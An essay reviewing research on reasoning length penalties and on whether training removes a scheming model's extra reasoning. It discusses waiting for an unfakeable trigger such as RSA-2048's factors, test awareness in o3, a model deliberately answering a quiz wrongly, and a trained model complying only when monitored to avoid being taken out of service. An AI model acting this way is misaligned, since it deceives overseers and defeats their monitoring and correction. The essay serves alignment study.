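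The searches may still have been useful. Swapping their content made little difference, but leaving them out of training made a large one. The models may have used the extra forward passes, or some regular pattern in the text unrelated to its apparent meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues show that we can't infer a text's function from its content, which is a weaker claim than saying the text has no function.

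In large reasoning models, the content does seem to matter. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, took five models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, had them reason about difficult multiple-choice questions, and then gave them back various texts of the same length before asking for an immediate answer. Compared with no text at all, accuracy changed as follows:

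| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own reasoning in shuffled order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The difference from the maze results probably comes from training. Valmeekam's models were trained on mismatched text, so using its content would not have helped them. Ballon's models were trained only on reasoning that matched the question, so mismatched text could lead them to wrong answers.

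Even so, in 4% to 11% of cases, depending on the benchmark, a model that would have been right without any reasoning was wrong after it. Shorter reasoning also went together with higher accuracy, though this seems to be mainly because models write more when a question is hard for them. Useful reasoning can also contain a lot of padding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning text barely lowered performance. How much performance drops depends on which half is removed. In the experiments by Ballon and colleagues, the last 40% of the text brought the steepest gains.

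### Latent tokens that only training needed

Some models reason without writing words. At each reasoning step, they feed the output of their last layer directly back in as the next input, and only the answer is text. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested two such designs, Coconut and CODI, both built on the small language model GPT-2. Each used exactly six of these fed-back inputs, called latent tokens, per question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed.

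On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost never needed any of the six tokens. On school mathematics, they typically settled on their answer after half to two thirds of the tokens. Models that reasoned in words needed 46% of their reasoning on one set of puzzles, 92% on the other, and nearly all of it in mathematics.

On the harder set of puzzles, a GPT-2 trained to answer directly got 76.0% right, and one that reasoned in words got 74.2%. Coconut got 98.0%, even though it could generally give the same answers with its latent tokens removed. So the tokens were of little use to the finished model, but something about training with them evidently helped. Coconut first learns from written reasoning, then replaces it with latent tokens one step at a time. This gradual training may have taught the network to solve the puzzles within its ordinary layers.

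This is a clearer case of vestigial reasoning than the loan model, because removing the tokens hardly changed anything. The tokens remained, however little they still helped, because their number was fixed and neither model could have used fewer.

### What length penalties remove

Developers who want shorter reasoning usually subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the common form, in which the penalty applies only to correct answers and wrong answers get zero reward. The average penalty on a filler passage is then proportional to the model's success rate. If the model solves a question one time in ten, a passage that lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.01 lowers the average reward by only 0.001. *Think Dense, Not Long* gives a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the questions as one reason why simple length penalties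 often lower accuracy.

A large penalty on length can remove reasoning that the model needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and a penalty of 0.005 per token, applied to both right and wrong answers. After 50 training steps, the average response to a school mathematics problem had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

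Training raised the model's average reward from about 0.15 to 0.21. Accuracy fell by 0.183, but the model used 49 fewer tokens, which reduced its token penalty by 0.245. The penalty of 0.005 per token was high enough that removing useful reasoning increased the reward. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the same change would have lowered the reward by about 0.13.

Other penalties have done better, including the one that Kassenaar and colleagues combined with hard token limits. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty worked surprisingly well for a 7-billion-parameter model on a yes-or-no task about stories. The researchers suspected that the penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing.

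The effect of a length penalty also depends on which tokens it applies to. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a penalty on whole responses cut their length by more than 56% on average, but lowered accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 3.9%. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt performance on competition problems, which need many steps. Penalizing some steps more than others shortened the average response from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 at the same accuracy of 53.4%. About a quarter of the text was therefore unnecessary, but the algorithm had to evaluate steps separately to find it. A single score for the whole response applies the length penalty to necessary and unnecessary steps alike, just as it applies the reward for a correct answer to both.

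Training a model to write to a particular length can even create waste. The legibility experiments rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers that came close to a stated number of tokens. With a target of 500, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. With a target of 10, it still wrote about 270 tokens after a short training run, and got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% for the target of 500. In a much longer run with a target of 50, the model learned to write exactly 50 tokens, in one case by stating the same wrong result twice, and mostly stopped doing useful calculations.

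### Shorter text and hidden reasoning

We can't tell from a fall in the number of tokens what happened to the reasoning, but we could find out by comparing a model's accuracy with and without its text, both before and after training with a length penalty. Suppose a model gets 90% right with its text before training. If it already gets 88% right without the text, nearly all of the text was unnecessary, and a penalty that removes it does little harm. If it gets only 40% right without the text before training but 85% afterwards, the model has learned to do within its layers what it used to write down.

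In the second case, users pay for fewer tokens but can no longer read the steps. A length penalty encourages models to reason without writing the steps down wherever possible, because a forward pass takes the same amount of compute whatever it computes. The loan rule is simple enough for a single pass, and so were the logic puzzles for Coconut. But a network has a limited number of layers, and the large gains that Ballon and colleagues measured suggest that today's models can't do all the reasoning for longer problems silently. The loan experiment also showed a weakness in the comparison, which is that a model that has never answered without reasoning may do badly simply because the format is new.

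Reasoning text can sometimes be shortened by changing only how it is encoded. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, noticed that reasoning models use many stock phrases, such as "Let me reconsider", whose later words are almost certain once the first has appeared. They gave three models single tokens for 250 common sequences like these. The models then used 8.1% fewer tokens on average, and their reasoning remained complete and readable. Accuracy held up in most of the 15 comparisons, though 11 were too noisy to rule out a small change. In one comparison, it fell from 78.1% to 74.8%.

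Stock phrases that look like filler may be useful. Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses contained more phrases for checking and correcting a step, while wrong ones contained more repeated hedging. They also warn that methods which delete reasoning steps look better on short problems than on long ones. In independent tests of one such method, TokenSkip, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points on long reasoning.

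Biddulph worries that a model penalized for every token might hide its reasoning in another way, by learning to pack more meaning into each token in a code that people can't read. In the legibility experiments, the researchers looked for such a code and found none. When they gradually lowered the target length, responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell to 47% from a peak of 80%, and the text remained mostly readable. They find this somewhat reassuring because many leading developers now train with token budgets, but they tested only small models.

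Researchers disagree about whether training should encourage models to reason in fewer words. Daniel Kokotajlo would rather let models ramble, because pressure to choose words carefully might also teach a model to choose words that avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden replies that more words leave more room for a hidden message, because each word has to carry less of it.

Biddulph even sees some value in vestigial text. He compares it to fossils, which are a poor guide to living animals but help biologists learn about earlier ones. A length penalty that made the loan model stop writing reasoning text would remove this record. But nationality never appeared in that text as the reason for a decision, so a reader looking for the hidden rule would have had to compare the model's treatment of Canadians and Americans anyway.

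## Would training remove the extra reasoning of a deceptive model?

Carlsmith uses the word "schemer" for a model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that doing its task well will serve its real goal. A model whose goal is the task itself can skip this step. If training removes unneeded reasoning, it should therefore favour this kind of model over schemers.

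The argument needs four premises:

1. A schemer does reasoning that an honest model doesn't do.
2. This reasoning uses up something scarce, such as layers, parameters or tokens.
3. Using it up lowers the reward, or goes against a bias of SGD towards quick computation.
4. The resulting pressure is strong enough to change the model before training ends.

If the model writes out its plans and developers penalize long outputs during training, the second and third premises are easy to accept. They are much more doubtful for reasoning inside a forward pass, because a forward pass takes the same time whatever it computes.

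### What a schemer has to think about

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts:

- **Deciding to play along.** The model works out that it will get more of what it wants later if it does well in training now.
- **Watching for an opportunity.** It checks whether it could escape or take power yet, and whether an apparent chance is a trap.
- **Early undermining.** It may also work against its developers while they still control it, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to keep its cover story consistent.

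The people most worried about scheming tend to expect the extra reasoning to be easy for a model. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the decision to play along, but less so for the rest of the reasoning. He compares a closely monitored model to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps. The model gets caught if it checks too little for traps, but checking too much makes it neglect its task and lose reward.

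A deceptive model that waits for a clear signal could use very little computation on its checks. In an example from Paul Christiano, the model waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Developers couldn't fake this signal during training, and the model could look for it in one episode out of a hundred. Carlsmith objects that such an obvious signal may never come, or may come only after the model has helped people block its ways of escaping.

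Early undermining lowers the reward whenever it makes the model do worse on a training task, so training pushes against it directly. But a schemer can avoid early undermining and behave exactly like a model that wants reward until a real opportunity comes. The speed argument has to apply to this more cautious schemer too.

Aside from speed, Carlsmith also considers whether a schemer might do its tasks slightly worse than a model that cares about them. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for the money and the other because he loves it. The second will probably pick up more of the small habits and tastes that make a good bricklayer. Carlsmith calls this disadvantage speculative and gives it little weight.

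### Ten steps out of ten thousand

To estimate how much computation a deceptive model would use in deciding to play along, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes ten steps, and the model finishes them before starting its task, the decision uses 0.1% of the available computation.

Carlsmith weighs this speed disadvantage against a possible advantage of schemers, that they can have simpler goals. Many long-term goals, including very simple ones, would give a model a reason to fake good behaviour, while an honest model needs a goal that matches what its developers want. He assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion, so a schemer that does without it saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. The extra reasoning uses a share of the model's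 computation a thousand times as large, so he thinks the speed disadvantage probably outweighs the simplicity advantage. He describes the calculation as very initial and hazy.

The loss doesn't include either percentage directly, so the comparison depends on how much computation and parameters each reduce the loss. Suppose that doubling the useful computation in a forward pass would lower the loss by 10%, from 2 to 1.8. Losing 0.1% of the computation would then raise the loss by about 0.0003. If doubling the parameters had the same effect, freeing 0.0001% of them would lower the loss by about 0.0000003. On these assumptions Carlsmith's ranking holds, but both effects are tiny.

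Carlsmith also allows for a second kind of penalty, where SGD favours fast computation even if it doesn't improve the reward. This would be an implicit bias, like the one Varma and colleagues suspected in grokking. Such a bias could make the 0.1% matter more than its effect on the loss suggests, but it could equally favour simple goals. The estimate doesn't include a measurement of the bias, so we don't know which it would do.

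The estimate is also too high if the model can do both kinds of reasoning at once. Each layer does many computations in parallel. A model that translates a sentence has to recognise the words and work out the grammar whatever its motives are, and it only has to decide to play along before it chooses its output. The ten steps could run alongside the useful ones without delaying them. They would still take up some neurons in each layer, but that raises the loss only if the network could otherwise have used those neurons to lower it. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of language models depend little on one another's results, so there may be room for a short side calculation.

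But today's models have far fewer than 1,000 layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so ten steps that each needed a whole layer would take up almost a third of them. Some critics doubt that a forward pass is deep enough for scheming. They point out that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't multiply numbers of unlimited length in one pass, even though training rewards correct multiplication much more directly than it rewards scheming. Others reply that the decision to play along takes only about six steps, and that language models already predict what a lying character will say next without spelling out the reasons for the lie. This reply is convincing about depth, but it doesn't show that training would lead a model to choose its own answers in this way.

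### Reusing the conclusion

Some researchers argue that a schemer would remember its conclusion and apply it whenever relevant, instead of deciding afresh each time. This would spread the computation for that reasoning over the whole of training. If the model went through the ten steps for only one input in 1,000, their average share of the computation would drop from 0.1% to 0.0001%. That is the same percentage as the saving in parameters, so the two would cancel out in Carlsmith's estimate.

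The objection is that ordinary language models keep no memory between training episodes, so the conclusion can last only if an update stores it in the parameters. For that to happen, the model has to reach the conclusion during an episode, and the gradient has to strengthen whatever produced it. Critics think this is implausible for reasoning inside a single forward pass, again because of its limited depth. It is easier to imagine in a model that writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for the result.

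Carlsmith notes that storing a conclusion also makes the model more complex, because the conclusion takes up parameters or space in some external memory. And the model would still have to keep checking whether it had an opportunity, because the answer could change at any time.

He also mentions that once the stored conclusion "do well in training" produces good behaviour by itself, SGD might fix it in place and remove the goal behind it. This possibility matters more than the saving, because the schemer would then become a model that does well out of habit. Weight decay would slowly shrink any parameters left over from the old goal, as it does those of other unused circuits.

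### Simplicity against speed

Evan Hubinger expects larger models to favour simplicity over speed. As Carlsmith reports his view, a bigger model has more computation available for each input, so it can use a simple algorithm that takes longer to run. Developers could favour fast algorithms by using the smallest model that fits the training data, but in experiments that compare models of different sizes, the smallest model that fits does worst on new data. Rohin Shah objects that current models don't fit their training data, so the experiments may not apply to them.

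Others doubt that simplicity makes much difference. By the time a model can scheme, it already has a concept of what its developers want, because it needs one to act as they want. An honest model could hold a second copy of that concept as its own goal, but a schemer's different goal has probably become about as complicated during training. A goal that just points to the existing concept may be the simplest, which would slightly favour a kind of honest model.

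On this view, what matters most is whether the model learns the right goal before it understands its training. Suppose a model's goal leads to the intended behaviour in 99% of training examples. Only the remaining 1% can correct the goal, so correction slows down as the goal gets closer to the intended one. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. If it understands its training before its goal is right, it may start behaving as intended in every example to avoid having its goal changed, and then no example corrects the goal.

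Developers could deliberately make extra reasoning a greater disadvantage for a model. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in readable text, and setting traps that take more thought to recognise. Some of these measures amount to using less capable models, which competing developers may not accept.

### Whether small steps lead away from scheming

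The speed argument compares two finished models, but gradient descent has to get from one to the other in small steps that each lower the loss. Some sceptics of deceptive alignment argue that this prevents schemers from arising. Scheming requires both a long-term goal and an understanding of training, and they argue that neither helps without the other. Caring slightly further into the future doesn't yet make it worthwhile for a model to play along with training, and it distracts the model from the current episode. Gradient descent therefore wouldn't select for either part on its own. The sceptics also expect a model to understand what its developers want well before it has long-term goals. On these grounds, some estimate the chance of deceptive alignment in highly advanced AI at below 1%.

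The first part of this argument describes a saddle point like the one with t × u, where neither factor helps while the other is zero. It is much weaker if either factor arises for another reason. A model may well learn about training because it has to predict text about machine learning, and developers may train it on long projects that encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith considers the need for small steps a fairly strong objection to the idea that SGD would create long-term goals because scheming is rewarded. But he thinks a gradual path might exist, and the objection doesn't apply to long-term goals that arise in other ways.

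The same limitation makes it harder to remove scheming. If a schemer behaves well only because of its extra reasoning, weakening that reasoning makes it behave worse, and the loss rises. Something else has to take over the work at the same time. Let r be the share of the good behaviour that comes from scheming and d the share that comes from a direct motive to do the task. With the cost of 0.0003 from above, a simple loss would be:

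loss = (1 − r − d)² + 0.0003 × r²

At first, all of the good behaviour comes from scheming (r = 1) and none from the direct motive (d = 0). The slope for r is 0.0006, so r falls slightly. This makes the behaviour a little worse, which gives d a slope too, so d grows to compensate. The direct motive gradually replaces scheming. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, r halves about every 231,000 steps. After a run of 142,000 steps, about 65% of the good behaviour would still come from scheming.

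At the average rate that Song and colleagues measured for Adam in flat directions, r would halve in under 1,000 steps. If the extra reasoning doesn't raise the loss, r stays at 1 under either method. So any of the three claims about waste (that training removes it entirely, gradually or never) could be true here, depending on the training method and on how much the extra reasoning raises the loss, which nobody has measured. These results also depend on the assumption that a direct motive can take over gradually. If a weak direct motive made the behaviour worse before a stronger one improved it, small training steps wouldn't complete the change.

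Carlsmith describes the hopeful outcome as a schemer that gets "relentlessly ground down" into a model that just seeks reward in each episode, because such a model is faster. He says this could happen if SGD selects strongly enough for speed and the route it takes doesn't affect the result. He also describes the reverse, where SGD turns a reward-seeker into a schemer because it selects for simpler goals.

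### Differences that slack can hide

Even if the extra reasoning carries a real penalty and training has a path to removing it, the pressure to do so may be too weak to matter. Carlsmith says that differences of this size could easily be "in the noise" compared with the effects of other choices, such as how much room developers give a model to write its reasoning or how early they stop training. With the gradient noise assumed in the earlier half-life calculations, the noise floor for a penalty of 0.0003 is about 0.3, so r would fluctuate considerably even after a very long run.

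Some researchers reject any argument that SGD will pick one imagined algorithm over another because it has the lower loss. They think training doesn't minimise the loss that strictly. Developers stop large runs early, and a network can often reach a lower loss by learning from a larger network's outputs than by training on the original data until it stops improving. Ordinary training therefore didn't find the lowest loss the network could reach. Defenders of the comparison reply that training selects on a mixture of loss and implicit bias, and that it is reasonable to hold one fixed and ask what the other favours. That method is sensible, but it doesn't show how strongly SGD responds to a loss difference of 0.0003.

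Reducing slack wouldn't help if training never covers the cases where schemers and honest models behave differently. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only golden objects in training. A model that pursues gold coins and one that pursues any golden object get the same reward, however hard the developers push for maximum reward.

The essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* observes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 can reason for thousands of steps, know a lot about AI training and sometimes cheat to get a reward. Yet their reasoning text showed no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments, even in a version not trained to be harmless. This is some evidence that scheming doesn't arise easily. It is little evidence about whether training would remove a deceptive model's extra reasoning, because a model that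 never schemed has no such reasoning to remove.

### Test awareness grew in training

Experiments on related kinds of reasoning can test whether reinforcement learning removes thoughts that a task doesn't require. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported one such experiment in September 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a closer study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya that OpenAI published in March 2026, examines part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed only to make it more capable. During that training, the share of responses to misbehaviour tests in which o3 said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

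The training included no tests of this kind, and on tests of ability the share stayed at zero throughout. The model may therefore have produced hardly any such reasoning during training, leaving a speed penalty little to remove. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for a broader kind of reasoning, about any graders, rewards or oversight that aren't part of the task as described. Metagaming increased on both types of test. For example, some of the model's reasoning was about whether hidden tests would run on its code after it had submitted it.

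Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the number of tokens stayed about the same. The increase also depended on what was at stake. In one quiz, comments about being tested became more common over training when a high score would block the model's release, but not when a low score would block it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that metagaming helps models earn rewards in many situations, and that large amounts of reinforcement learning may therefore tend to produce it. In the online discussion of *Metagaming matters*, one researcher offers an informal rule for predicting where it appears, which is to imagine a model that has only ever been rewarded for results on difficult tasks and ask when thinking about the grading would have helped it. The rule fits the examples, but the examples don't directly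 show that these thoughts earned reward, since that would require comparing the rewards of responses with and without them.

The thoughts didn't always help outside training. Axel Højmark of Apollo Research described a related model that had been trained further for capability and often tried to work out what a test was for. On a quiz, it seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, and deliberately gave wrong answers. A habit that helps on average in training can go wrong in an unfamiliar test, as the arithmetic-checking habit did with 2 + 2.

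Later training, including safety training, had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in the first row could mean that the model had learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI couldn't yet tell which.

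None of this reasoning has to be scheming. A model that wants reward for its own sake also thinks about graders, and a model that wants to please its developers may too. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied the o3 checkpoints says that many people took the model for a plain reward-seeker, but that the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The difference matters because a schemer has more to reason about than a reward-seeker. Both have to think about what earns reward, so that part doesn't put a schemer at a disadvantage. But a schemer also has to work out that getting reward serves its long-term goal, keep checking for an opportunity and, if it tries early undermining, avoid getting caught.

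### Whether the reasoning affects behaviour

Text about graders could be vestigial, in which case we could learn little from its growth about what drives the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does. It trained two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of programming and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. For example, if the first copy then writes 70% of its programs in the style its graders reward, and the second copy writes 40% in that same style, the gap of 30 percentage points measures how far the model sides with the grader.

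This gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then needed it to finish the task. At the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded than it had at the early checkpoint.

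Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known tendencies. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks had an average gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the original model, so the method seems to measure a real tendency. It shows that beliefs about the grader influence behaviour more after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the model uses this kind of computation. The written thoughts may still be partly unnecessary, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

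### When reasoning about oversight earns the reward

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, October 2026) reports the experiment closest to the speed argument. The team first trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible over time and to know how monitoring works. This training contained no examples of behaving differently when nobody was watching. They then used reinforcement learning on three tasks with a company policy that made the model less helpful, such as recommending an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. The reward depended on work quality and on following the policy. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that followed the policy only when monitored would earn the same reward as one that always followed it.

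The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the policy when monitored than when not, and how often it reasoned about oversight in monitored episodes:

| Task | Gap before | Gap after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling plans | 10 points | 95 points | 11% | 99–100% |
| Checking code | 1 point | 61 points | 2% | 97–99% |
| Answering sensitive questions | 18 points | 43 points | 26% | 92–99% |

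The gaps are averages over four runs, and the ranges cover the individual runs. A typical line of thought was that breaking the policy could get the model taken out of service, and then it couldn't help anyone in future.

An honest model doesn't need this reasoning, but this model did. It disliked the policy, and before reinforcement learning it followed it in only 9.9% of monitored sales episodes. A judge model attributed 71% of those cases to reasoning about staying in service to help people. Suppose the model reasons about oversight in 11% of episodes, follows the policy in 80% of these and in 1% of the others, and gets a reward of 1 for following it. By the formula for the filler passage, the average push on the logit for such reasoning is:

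0.11 × 0.89 × (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.077

If the extra text lowered the reward by 0.01, the push towards the reasoning would still be about 0.076. The reasoning is less efficient than simply following the policy, but it earns more reward than the alternatives this model tries, so training makes it more common. The reasoning still had a function after training, since the model followed the policy much less often when it believed nobody was watching.

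The result depended on the model's starting point. A control model without the implanted goals went through the same reinforcement learning and showed no such dependence on monitoring in two of the three tasks. In the third, it showed some, apparently because of a tendency to follow the policy rather than reasoning about oversight. However, the control had received much less training beforehand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goals.

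The result has other limits. The researchers chose the traits because they expected them to lead to this behaviour, and worded each task so that such reasoning was common at the start. They haven't yet compared the programs' classifications of the reasoning with human judgements. The effect reappeared fully in one other model, partly in another and not at all in the Nemotron models they tried. It also didn't spread to a test in which a model has to report a recommendation that it be replaced. In that test, the share of misleading reports fell from 13% to between 4.5% and 11%.

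Each run lasted only 20 steps, and one of the code-checking runs ended with a gap of just 2 points. In two of the tasks, the gap peaked early and then shrank in some runs as training went on. Longer training might therefore make a model obey all the time instead of only when monitored. A speed penalty wouldn't have to be the cause, because a habit of following the policy could spread from monitored episodes to unmonitored ones through shared parameters.

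Mitrani Hadida and colleagues didn't penalize the model for the length of its reasoning, so their runs don't show what a penalty would do once the model follows the policy almost every time it is monitored. At that point, responses that complied without the reasoning would get slightly more reward, if the model ever produced any. Repeating the runs with a length penalty would test this. If the reasoning disappeared and the model behaved the same whether or not it was monitored, the penalty would have removed the scheming. If the reasoning disappeared from the text but the model still behaved differently when unmonitored, the model would be making the same decision within its forward passes.
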